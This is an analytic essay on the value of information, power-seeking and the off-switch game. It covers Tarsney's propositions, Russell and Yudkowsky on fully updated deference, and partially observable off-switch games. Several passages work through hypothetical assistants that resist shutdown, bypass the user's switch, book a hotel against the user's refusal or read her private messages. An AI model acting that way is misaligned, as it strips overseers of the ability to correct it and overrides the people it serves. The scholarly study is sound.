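In the storm example, the blocked camera is equivalent to the clear one with a quarter of its readings reversed at random. The reversals don't depend on the weather, so no utility function over the crop and the weather makes the blocked camera the better one.

Adding noise to the blocked camera's signals can't reproduce those of the clear camera. Let x be the probability of reporting a storm after the blocked camera shows a storm, and y the probability of reporting one after it shows fine weather. To match the clear camera, x and y would have to satisfy 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.9 and 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.1. The only solution has x = 1.5, which is not a probability. The clear camera must therefore be strictly better for some goals, such as the forecaster's when covering yields 60.

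Many pairs of signals can't be ranked in this way. Suppose a cautious camera never misses a storm but gives a false warning on 30 per cent of fine nights. Neither this camera nor the clear one is a noisy version of the other. The better choice for the forecaster depends on what a covered crop is worth.

| Yield of a covered crop | Expected yield with the clear camera | Expected yield with the cautious camera |
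|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 70 |
| 60 | 83.4 | 79.6 |
| 90 | 93.6 | 94.9 |

When a covered crop yields 90, a false warning reduces the yield only a little and a missed storm reduces it a lot, so the cautious camera is better. An observer who doesn't know how much the forecaster values a covered crop can predict that the forecaster won't prefer the blocked camera to the clear one, but not whether it will choose the clear camera or the cautious one.

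The theorem also ranks predictive models that an agent consults. The supplier's software has the same accuracy as the clear camera, so as a signal about tonight's weather it is at least as good as the old software for every goal. This doesn't justify handing decisions over to the model, because the theorem assumes that the agent interprets each reading correctly and makes its own choice.

### Random goals and larger sets of options

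Blackwell's theorem allows ties, so it doesn't establish that an agent with an unknown goal will probably seek better information. Tarsney addresses this in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) by asking what an agent with a randomly generated utility function would do.

The agent faces a finite decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. Every path ends in one outcome from a set of at least three. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice, which may be to choose at random. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. Let L(t) be the set of lotteries available to the agent at the start of tree t.

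Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goal with three conditions on how its utility function is drawn. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change how likely the function is. Every region of possible utility functions has nonzero probability. The chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero. The agent maximises expected utility and chooses at random between options that tie.

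Power, in this framework, is the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries. Tarsney defines it in several ways, two of which matter most for information:

- *Inclusion:* tree t₁ gives more power than t₂ if L(t₁) contains every lottery in L(t₂) and at least one other.
- *Interiority:* t₁ gives more power than t₂ if L(t₂) lies entirely inside L(t₁) without touching its edge.

A random agent is more likely to choose t₁ than t₂ if t₁ has more power by inclusion (Proposition 1). The agent can't do worse with t₁, because everything in t₂ is still available. For any extra lottery in t₁, some utility function ranks it above everything in t₂, and slightly different functions rank it there too. The chance of drawing one of these functions is therefore above zero, which makes t₁ the more likely choice.

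A random agent will choose t₁ with probability 1 if t₁ has more power by interiority (Proposition 2). This is because the agent can take its favorite lottery in t₂, move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and still have a lottery that t₁ offers.

Tarsney applies this to information by comparing an agent that acts now with one that observes first and then chooses among the same actions. As in Good's proof, the observing agent can ignore the result, so it keeps every lottery it had. It may also gain new ones by acting differently after different results. Tarsney treats improving one's own thinking like gathering evidence, since an agent that thinks better can extract more information from the evidence it already has. He concludes that the two propositions cover the claim that acquiring information is a convergent instrumental goal.

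The storm example shows how strong this prediction is. Suppose the three outcomes are an intact crop, a covered crop and a ruined crop, and each gets a utility drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In two cases out of three, the covered crop is the best or the worst outcome, so the agent makes the same choice whatever the camera shows. In the remaining third, replacing the blocked camera with the clear one helps about 75 per cent of the time. About 25 per cent of agents therefore have a reason to clear the tree, and the others are indifferent. If clearing carries no penalty and the indifferent agents toss a coin, 62.5 per cent of all agents will clear it. If clearing carries even the smallest penalty, the indifferent agents will leave the tree alone and the share that clears it will fall below 25 per cent.

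This decision satisfies inclusion but not interiority, because "always cover" remains at the edge of the available lotteries however good the camera is. Interiority does hold when an agent faces three buttons that produce three different outcomes, and every way of wiring the buttons to the outcomes is equally likely. Each button then has a one-in-three chance of producing each outcome, but an agent with a wiring diagram can choose any outcome. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes will therefore want the diagram.

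Such agents will also take risks to get the diagram. Suppose that trying to get it leads to the agent's worst outcome with probability p, and that its worst, middle and best outcomes have utilities 0, m and 1. The agent's expected utility is 1 − p if it tries and (1 + m)/3 if it presses a button blindly. Trying is better whenever p is below (2 − m)/3, which is at least 1/3 because m is at most 1. An observer who knew nothing about the agent's goal could therefore predict that it would accept, say, a 30 per cent risk of its worst outcome.

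### What the propositions assume

The propositions hold for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will continue to do so and that their goals won't change. Tarsney calls the first assumption substantive, and is sceptical of the argument that exploitation will eventually turn every capable system into an expected utility maximiser. The part about information also assumes that the observation is free and that the agent's average belief after observing equals its belief before.

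This is the same idealisation as in Good's theorem when the agent is gathering evidence. The idealisation is harder to justify for self-improvement, because only a non-ideal agent can gain from better thinking, and such an agent may have no reliable probabilities for what it would conclude afterwards. The model covers an upgrade if the agent can estimate those probabilities, for instance from trials on stored pictures, and the upgrade leaves its goal and options unchanged.

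Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict random agents' choices, even if it only had to make higher-ranked situations more likely to be chosen and equally ranked ones equally likely. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. Another lets it raise any one outcome to probability 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that is happy with two of the outcomes prefers to rule out the third, which gives an expected utility of 1 rather than 0.8. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers to raise its probability, which gives 0.6 rather than 0.5. The choice between the clear camera and the cautious one similarly depends on whether the agent cares more about avoiding ruin or about keeping open crops on fine nights.

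For this reason, Tarsney expects the propositions to predict more about agents that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. The wiring diagram gives the agent this kind of power over the three outcomes. A clearer camera improves only one choice and does not change the weather.

### Having, seeking and the price

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take, and he might fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would act irrationally if it stopped to improve its mind first. Some people reply that such improvements would have few downsides for a superintelligence.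 Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so a claim about downsides is already a claim about the agent's goals.

Gallow also draws desires at random, and finds that rational agents are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires, or give them more choices later. He finds no such bias towards cognitive enhancement. This appears to conflict with Tarsney's conclusion, but the result depends heavily on how the analyst describes the outcomes. Gallow calls a decision "small world" if two different choices could lead to the same outcome as described, and "grand world" if they never could. The calculation that gave 62.5 per cent was small world, because its outcomes included the state of the crop but not whether the tree was standing.

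If the outcomes also include whether the tree is standing, a random agent may value "covered crop, tree standing" and "covered crop, tree felled" very differently. Felling the tree then removes some lotteries and adds others, so Proposition 1 no longer applies. With six independent utilities instead of three, one for each state of the crop with and without the tree, the chance that a random agent fells the tree is only about 51 per cent.

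Gallow's critics can reply that an agent with a real final goal, such as a good harvest, usually cares little about the side effects of getting information. That is plausible for many goals, but it assumes something about what the agent wants, and the aim was to avoid such assumptions. A better reply uses Gallow's own finding that agents favour choices that give them more choices later. Without a camera, the forecaster has two plans, to cover the crop or to leave it open. With a camera it has four, because it can also cover the crop only after a warning or only after a fine reading. The bias towards having more choices later may therefore also favour getting information, although this doesn't show how strongly.

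Gallow also points out that some definitions make power trivially useful, such as defining it as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that his propositions go beyond restating a definition, because they also imply that some agents will make sacrifices or take risks for a larger set of options. The three-button example supports this reply, but the storm example supports it only for the minority of random agents whose choice the camera could change.

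Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that arguments about convergence tend to merge. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

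Thorstad writes about power, but one example he discusses concerns information. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that must cure cancer as quickly as possible, and gives every living person tumours so that it can run medical trials, which would provide very valuable information. Thorstad replies that a system with a good grasp of morality would not treat speed as its only aim, and reports that the language model GPT-4o rejected the plan when he proposed it. A model's response to a proposed plan is weak evidence of how it would act as an agent, but his main point doesn't depend on the test. Whether a system would run the trials depends on how much it cares about the people they would harm, as well as on the value of the information.

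Thorstad also questions whether randomly drawn goals tell us anything about real agents. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that most ways of reassigning an agent's rewards among states favour keeping options open over shutting down. Thorstad imagines adding a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If the network is big enough, the same counting implies that most agents would tend to enter it. If a sophisticated agent would see those states as much alike, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Training also doesn't pick goals at random. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have had values that favoured robbing her, but that doesn't mean it was only luck that they didn't.

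This is a serious objection to treating 62.5 or 25 per cent as a forecast about any actual system. It is less damaging to Blackwell's theorem, which covers every utility function over the states and so doesn't depend on how anyone samples those functions. Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems have random goals. He allows that an agent might be averse to seeking power in itself, but argues that someone who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction. An observer who knows how the agent was trained may have reason to expect one more than the other.

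A general improvement in reasoning is less open than a single observation to the objection that information is worthless when it can't change a choice. Suppose an improvement bears on ten unrelated decisions and has a 25 per cent chance of being useful in each. The chance that it helps with at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. An observer therefore has better grounds to expect an agent to value clearer thinking than a clearer view of one patch of sky. But the agent still has to weigh the total gain against what it must give up, and an observer who knows nothing about its goal can't tell what it would sacrifice or whom it would harm.

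## An assistant that can ask before it acts

The forecaster could harm its neighbour because it wanted a better view for its own ends and gave no weight to the neighbour's loss. An assistant that tries to do what its user wants, but is unsure what that is, needs information about the user, which it can get by asking. If it also lets the user decide, the value of information gives it a reason to stay under the user's control. This is the strongest case for regarding the incentive as benign.

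### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a small formal model. An assistant has a plan, and its user can switch the assistant off. Let U be the utility the user would get from the plan, on a scale where shutdown is worth 0. The user knows U, but the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant aims to maximise the user's utility.

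The model belongs to a family called assistance games. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three premises behind them: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The assistant has three options:

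- It can disable the switch and carry out the plan, which has expected utility E[U].
- It can turn itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the plan and letting the user either approve it or press the switch.

A rational user approves the plan if U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. Deferring therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is max(U, 0). Whatever value U has, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average:

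E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So deferring is never worse than the better of the other two options. Its advantage over acting is the average loss that the user's veto prevents, E[max(−U, 0)]. Its advantage over shutdown is the average gain that the user's approval allows, E[max(U, 0)]. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the smaller of these:

Δ = min{E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)]}

If the assistant thinks the plan might help the user and might also hurt them, both quantities are positive, so deferring is strictly best.

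Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem. The user's decision is the observation, and it reveals whether U is positive. The theorem doesn't cover handing the choice to someone else, as the assistant does here, but a rational and fully informed user chooses what the assistant would choose if it knew U.

The result depends on the user's decision being connected to U. If lightning hit the switch at random and left the plan running with probability p, waiting would be worth p × E[U], which can't exceed the larger of E[U] and 0. An assistant that is already certain of U also gains nothing by waiting, and it expects to lose if there is any chance the user will make the wrong choice.

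### What a question is worth

Neth retells an example by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth the average, 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, and her average utility is then 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

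Now suppose Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice would like the hotel, with her utility anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Asking is still better, but the gain has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

If the range runs from −L to 100 − L, with L no more than 50, the gain is L²/200. Halving the worst possible loss therefore cuts the incentive to a quarter. Each answer that teaches Rob about Alice's taste in hotels will usually narrow its uncertainty, so Rob has less reason to ask as it learns.

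Rob should also ask only if the gain outweighs the burden on Alice of answering. If she values the time and attention it takes at 1 unit, Rob should ask in the less certain case, where asking yields 17 and not asking yields 10, but not in the more certain case, where the yield from asking falls to 39.5. Freedman and Gleave argue in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) that the result assumes that giving feedback is no burden, that the user is rational, and that the game is played only once, and that relaxing any of these assumptions slightly can produce an assistant that resists correction.

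Designers can't fix this by making the assistant as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to defer but made the assistant worse at choosing what to propose, and this loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the answer may be wrong

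Neth changes the hotel example by allowing Alice's answer to be misleading with a small probability ε. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. With a range of −10 to 90, deferring is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This is less than the 40 from booking outright once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. The same calculation for other ranges gives very different limits.

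| Range of Alice's utility | Book without asking | Ask, with a reliable answer | Error rate above which booking is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 30.8% |
| −20 to 80 | 30 | 32 | 5.9% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

If Rob is uncertain, it will keep deferring despite many wrong answers, but if it is very confident, it will stop deferring even when it expects only one error in 9,000. Neth concludes that for any error rate above zero, some level of confidence is enough to make the assistant act alone.

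All of Good's assumptions still hold in this example, so Rob should be willing to hear Alice's answer if it is free. But hearing the answer is not the same as obeying it. At an error rate of 2 per cent, a refusal leaves Rob thinking there is still a 15.5 per cent chance that she would like the hotel. Booking against her word is then worth 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5, or about 2.8, which is better than nothing. Rob would listen and then book anyway. (Neth also argues that some agents would not even want to hear the answer, a possibility that belongs with the agents that turn down free information.)

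The 1.2 per cent limit assumes that Alice is as likely to be wrong when she would hate the hotel as when she hardly cares. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a user who makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, which favours their result. Suppose Alice answers at random when her utility is between −2 and 2 and correctly otherwise. She is still wrong 2 per cent of the time, but her mistakes reduce her utility by only 0.02 on average, so deferring is worth 40.48 and Rob should ask. But lies and garbled speech needn't follow this pattern, and some users are unreliable when the stakes are highest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

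An assistant may therefore be right not to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues which found that, when people are imperfectly rational, an assistant that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows every order. Neth accepts that overruling Alice can be reasonable if Rob's initial beliefs about her are reasonable. But designers want an off switch because they may have specified the assistant's goal badly, and they could specify its initial beliefs just as badly. Suppose Rob believes the range is −10 to 90, when −40 to 60 would be accurate, and answers are wrong 2 per cent of the time. Rob's mistaken confidence leads Rob to book without asking, and so prevents Rob from discovering the mistake. Booking without asking is really worth 10, while asking would have been worth about 17.5.

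### When the assistant knows something the user doesn't

Alice knows everything that matters about the hotel, but in practice an assistant often knows things its user doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) extend the model to cover this case and find that an assistant can have reason to bypass the switch even when the user is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

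In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to be of a legacy or a modern type, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
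| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can judge only by the version. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the user approves only on version 2.0, and the overall expected payoff is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then averages 1. With modern code, the user approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall expected payoff rises to 1.75, so the best assistant acts without asking half the time.

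The original result still holds if the assistant knows nothing useful that the user doesn't, in the sense that some best pair of strategies has the assistant always defer. If the user knows nothing useful that the assistant doesn't, the assistant never defers in some best pair. Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant that has three equally likely versions. One type of code yields 1, −2 and 3 on versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and the other yields −5, 3 and 3. If the user can see only the first digit of the version, the assistant should always ask, which gives the pair an expected value of 1. If the user can see the whole number, always asking has an expected value of 7/6, but running the first type of code at once and asking only about the second raises it to 4/3.

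Letting the user and the assistant talk before they act has a similar effect. In the deletion game, if the assistant could tell the user which type of code it had written, the user could make the right choice every time, and their expected payoff would be 2. It would also be 2 if the user told the assistant the version and the assistant decided alone. More generally, if the assistant can report everything it has seen, it can always defer without lowering the expected payoff, and if the user can report everything they have seen, the assistant never needs to defer.

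When communication is limited, allowing more messages never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can make the assistant defer either more or less often. Garber and colleagues prove that in some games the assistant defers less often when it can send more messages, and in others when the user can send fewer. Changing the number of possible messages changes which combinations of circumstances the pair can act on, and the best of those combinations may require the assistant to defer less often.

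The user and the assistant share a payoff, and by that measure the user is better off when the assistant follows these strategies. Garber and colleagues respond that a payoff function may leave out part of what the user cares about, so bypassing the switch to maximise it could leave the user worse off. They also find that giving the user better information can lower the payoff if the user ignores what the assistant's decision to ask reveals. The assistant could then have an incentive to keep the user less informed. They leave open how often games like these arise outside their examples.

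### When the assistant has learned all it can

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection concerns what happens as the assistant keeps learning. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates it with an AI that thinks its users want one of three things and starts work on one of them. When the users reach for the off switch, the AI rules out the option it was working on and considers the other two equally likely.

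Suppose the AI could achieve a value of 100 if it knew which of the two goals was right, but only 50 if it divided its efforts between them. If it shuts down, the users will do the work themselves and achieve 60, because they are less capable but know what they want. The AI therefore prefers shutdown to dividing its efforts. But it could also avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right, and then pursue it. This is worth 100 minus the value lost in learning, so the AI will prefer it to shutdown if that loss is less than 40. Since the AI can foresee this, it has reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

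If the AI would achieve 100 by the users' own standards, they should want it to stay on. The danger arises if its three candidates never included what they want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. It asks for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and makes red paperclips. The AI asked sincerely and found the answer useful, but asking did not help the people.

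Arbital explains why it is difficult to preserve an AI's deference by making it believe it can't learn any more. The AI defers because it believes that what people do reflects the goal it ought to have, so it can learn the goal by watching them. If it believed that no observation could show which goal was right, it would pursue the average of the remaining candidates as though that were a fixed goal.

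In a reply printed by Astral Codex Ten, Russell says that "do nothing, keep observing" is itself a plan, so the assistant should propose it too and let the user decide, unless it is certain that the plan is harmless. He adds that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. If the AI's final idea of what people want were very slightly wrong, people might still get 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve alone.

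Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before the AI is certain. He expects that any learning rule anyone now knows how to write down would leave the AI with a goal far from human values at that point. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to switch off, but if the designers made a mistake in the rule, the AI wouldn't let them correct it.

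In the earlier example, whether the AI should obey the switch depends heavily on how much it doubts its whole list of candidates. Suppose the AI gives probability d to all of them being wrong, in which case staying on would achieve 0 instead of the 60 that people could manage alone. Compared with shutdown, staying on gains 40 with probability 1 − d and loses 60 with probability d. If d is 10 per cent, the AI should obey the switch as long as it thinks people wrongly press it, or wrongly fail to press it, less than about 14 per cent of the time. If d is 1 per cent, the limit is about 1.5 per cent. If d is zero, any chance of human error is enough for the AI to resist.

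Russell's reply therefore works as long as the AI keeps a reasonable doubt about its own understanding, but Yudkowsky's objection applies once that doubt is gone. Yudkowsky expects every rule people could write down to end badly, which nobody has shown. But Russell's reply requires designers to build in a doubt that survives everything the AI learns, and the off-switch game doesn't show how.

### The user's answer or a cheaper source

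The off-switch game also assumes that the assistant can learn only from the user's decision. In their conclusion, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* treats the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference. The other two are that the assistant's uncertainty is well calibrated and that the user's decisions are rational enough to be informative.

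Suppose Rob, with the range of −40 to 60, can find out whether Alice would like the hotel by reading her old messages, which would be as reliable as asking her. Asking loses 1 unit of value because Alice has to answer, and reading loses 0.1. Asking is then worth 17 and reading is worth 17.9, so Rob reads the messages. After that, her answer can't change its choice, so it has no reason to ask her. When sources are equally reliable, Rob has reason to use whichever loses the least value, whether or not that source is the user.

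Alice might object to Rob reading the messages, and since Rob's goal is her utility, her objection counts against it. This gives her more protection than the forecaster's neighbour had. If Rob knew that her objection would lower her utility by 3 units, it would ask her instead. But if it thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance of that, the expected loss is 0.6, and reading is still better, at 17.3 against 17 for asking. Asking her permission first would take as much of her time as asking about the hotel. And if Rob could learn the same thing from her friends' messages, their privacy would count only as far as Rob expected Alice to care about it.

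If designers want the assistant to leave the decision to the user even when it could get the information more easily elsewhere, they have to give it a reason other than information. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of additional utilities, including a penalty tied to whether the off switch still works, and claims that they guarantee that the assistant accepts correction in an adapted version of the game by Garber and colleagues. Rob would ask Alice instead of reading her messages if it valued her say at more than 0.3 units. If it were 90 per cent sure that she would like the hotel, it would have to value her say at more than 0.5 units, because it would otherwise book the room without consulting anything.

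## Agents that turn down free information

Rob had reason to skip a question when the answer was worth less than the time Alice would spend giving it. Some agents have reason to refuse even free information. Good's theorem rules this out only for an agent that maximises expected utility, is certain that it will update correctly, and is in a world that doesn't react to its observations. For each agent in this section, one of those conditions fails.

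### Extra weight on bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rule called risk-weighted expected utility, which lets an agent pay special attention to how badly things could go. The agent starts with the utility of its worst possible outcome. It then adds each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on its chance of doing at least that well. If the possible utilities, from worst to best, are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, the value of an option is

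u₁ + Σ r(P(at least uᵢ)) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs from the second outcome to the last and r turns probabilities into weights. If r leaves every probability unchanged, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might square each probability, so that a 90 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.81 and a 50 per cent chance only 0.25.

In the storm example, with covering at 60, the possible yields are 0, 60 and 100. A forecaster that squares its probabilities values each plan at

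60 × P(at least 60)² + 40 × P(100)²

| Plan | Chance of at least 60 | Chance of 100 | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave open without looking | 70% | 70% | 60 × 0.49 + 40 × 0.49 | 49 |
| Cover without looking | 100% | 0% | 60 × 1 + 40 × 0 | 60 |
| Follow the blocked camera | 91% | 49% | 60 × 0.828 + 40 × 0.240 | 59.3 |
| Follow the clear camera | 97% | 63% | 60 × 0.941 + 40 × 0.397 | 72.3 |

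Without a camera, this forecaster would cover the crop, which guarantees 60 units. If it follows the blocked camera, it has a 9 per cent chance of leaving the crop open in a storm and getting nothing. The chance of a full harvest doesn't quite make up for that risk, so the forecaster declines to look and would give up as much as 0.7 units to avoid looking.

After a fine reading, the forecaster would no longer want to cover the crop, although it seems that it still could. The chance of a fine night would then be 84.5 per cent, and an open crop would be worth 0.845² × 100 = 71.4, which is more than the 60 for a covered one. Averaged over the two readings, the forecaster will value its choices after looking at 0.42 × 60 + 0.58 × 71.4 = 66.6, but before looking it values the same plan at 59.3. For an expected utility maximiser these two figures are always equal, and Good's proof depends on that.

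In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak argues that it can be irrational to look for more evidence when the gains don't offset the risk that the evidence will mislead. In the storm example, the misleading evidence is a reading of "fine" before a storm. In *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow add that if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for an agent that cares only about the accuracy of its beliefs.

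The cautious forecaster still wants the tree gone. Clearing it raises the value of its best plan from 60 to 72.3, so it would give up as much as 12.3 units to have the tree removed, compared with 9.2 for the original forecaster. Its caution about misleading evidence makes a good view more valuable to it, but also makes a camera worthless unless the camera is right more than about 71 per cent of the time.

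### Probabilities that spread out

When an agent has too little information to settle on one probability, some theories let it keep a set of probabilities and update each one separately. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* that such an agent may be willing to pay to avoid free information.

Two urns hold 10 marbles each. Ten of the 20 marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet wins 3 units if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. However the marbles are divided, the overall chance of black is one half, so the bet is worth 1. If the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black spreads from one half to the whole range from 0 to 1, because that urn could hold anything from no black marbles to ten. The value of the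 bet then ranges from −1 to 3. Philosophers call this spreading dilation.

The agent's response depends on its decision rule. Under gamma-maximin, it picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility. Whichever urn it learns it has, it then refuses the bet, because the bet's minimum is −1 and refusing gives 0. The agent can foresee this, so it will give up anything up to 1 unit to avoid being told.

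The forecaster could also have reason to turn down free information. Suppose its camera is perfect, but a fault may have swapped the labels "storm" and "fine", and the forecaster has no idea how likely that is. Before looking, it leaves the crop open and expects a payoff of 70. After either reading, the chance of a storm could be anything from 0 to 1, so under gamma-maximin it covers the crop for a payoff of 60. It would therefore give up as much as 10 units to avoid looking. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that agents with sets of probabilities can do better by ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what they want to predict.

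Bradley and Steele compare the agent to a committee. One member is sure that all the black marbles are in the first urn, and another is sure that they are all in the second. Each would want to know which urn the coin selected if they could then decide alone whether to bet. But both know that the committee would disagree and refuse the bet, so they vote against finding out.

A more permissive rule excludes an option only if every member of the committee agrees that another option is better. Bradley and Steele prove that under this rule the agent may pay to avoid free evidence but never has to, which they regard as an acceptable compromise. The compromise is generous, because in the urn example the agent could pay up to 1.5 units to protect a bet worth 1. If the evidence arrives, the committee might refuse the bet when it would win and accept it when it would lose. For a member who is sure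 where the black marbles are, that outcome averages −0.5, which is 1.5 less than the bet is worth.

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld wrote in 2008 that if a theory of rational choice should never permit paying to avoid free data, the only suitable theory they know is the Bayesian one with a single prior that obeys the usual axioms. Neth quotes this passage in *Rational Aversion to Information* and replies that even this theory permits such payments once the agent can doubt its own updating.

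### When looking is itself evidence

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that the agent performs it. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, taking only the closed box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has an expected value of $101,000, so an evidential agent takes only the closed box. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. Since the choice can't change what is in the closed box, a causal agent takes both.

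Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz showed in 1980 that Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory. Skyrms illustrates the failure in *The Value of Knowledge* with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent is offered a free look inside the closed box, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who look. Whatever the agent sees, it will then do $1,000 better by taking both boxes. The agent refuses to look because it knows that it would take both boxes after looking, and that people who take both usually find the closed box empty.

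Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, point out that an evidential agent would pay a dollar not to be told what is in the box, in order to control its own later choice. They find a different case more damaging. A prisoner, John, will go free if a fair coin landed heads and be tortured if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light shows green for heads or red for tails, and it is right 90 per cent of the time. John sees red. He can pay a dollar to make the light show red in any later round, however the coin landed. His captors erase his memory of each round after it ends, and he is sure that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

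If John doesn't pay, he should think torture is 90 per cent likely. If he does pay, the red light he sees may be the rigged one from the second round, which would give him no evidence, so his estimate falls to between 50 and 90 per cent. An agent following evidential decision theory would therefore pay, although paying can't change the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the argument depends on a disputed view of what people should believe when they don't know which round they are in.

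John's case also shows a limit of Hibbard's remedy for the delusion box. John's utility concerns the state of the world, since he cares about being tortured and not about the colour of a light, yet he still pays to spoil his own source of information. To protect its sensors, an agent may need both a utility function that refers to the world and a decision rule that takes into account what its acts cause.

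Causal decision theory avoids this mistake but has a related weakness. Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, shows that the theory can recommend against a free observation when the act of observing is a symptom of something the agent cares about. Suppose damp air often comes before a storm and also affects the forecaster's circuits, making it more likely to look through its camera. Looking would then raise its estimate of the chance of a storm from 30 to 65 per cent. Even a fine reading from the blocked camera would lower this only to 44 per cent, which is still high enough to make covering the crop the better choice. So if the forecaster looks, it will cover the crop whatever it sees.

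Looking doesn't cause storms, so a causal forecaster uses the 30 per cent figure when deciding whether to look. By that figure, always covering the crop is worth 60 and leaving it open is worth 70. The forecaster declines to look because it would always cover the crop if it looked and would leave it open otherwise. If it could commit in advance to covering only after a warning, it would expect 74.2 and would look. Maher proves that causal decision theory never recommends against free observation if the agent can control its later choices. The problem also disappears if the forecaster can sense the damp air directly, because it would then learn nothing new from the fact that it had looked.

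### Doubt about one's own updating

Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that it will update correctly, and an agent can lack that certainty even if it always does update correctly. Neth argues that a reasonable agent should not be certain, because its response to evidence is a fact about the future, and people have plenty of evidence that they respond badly.

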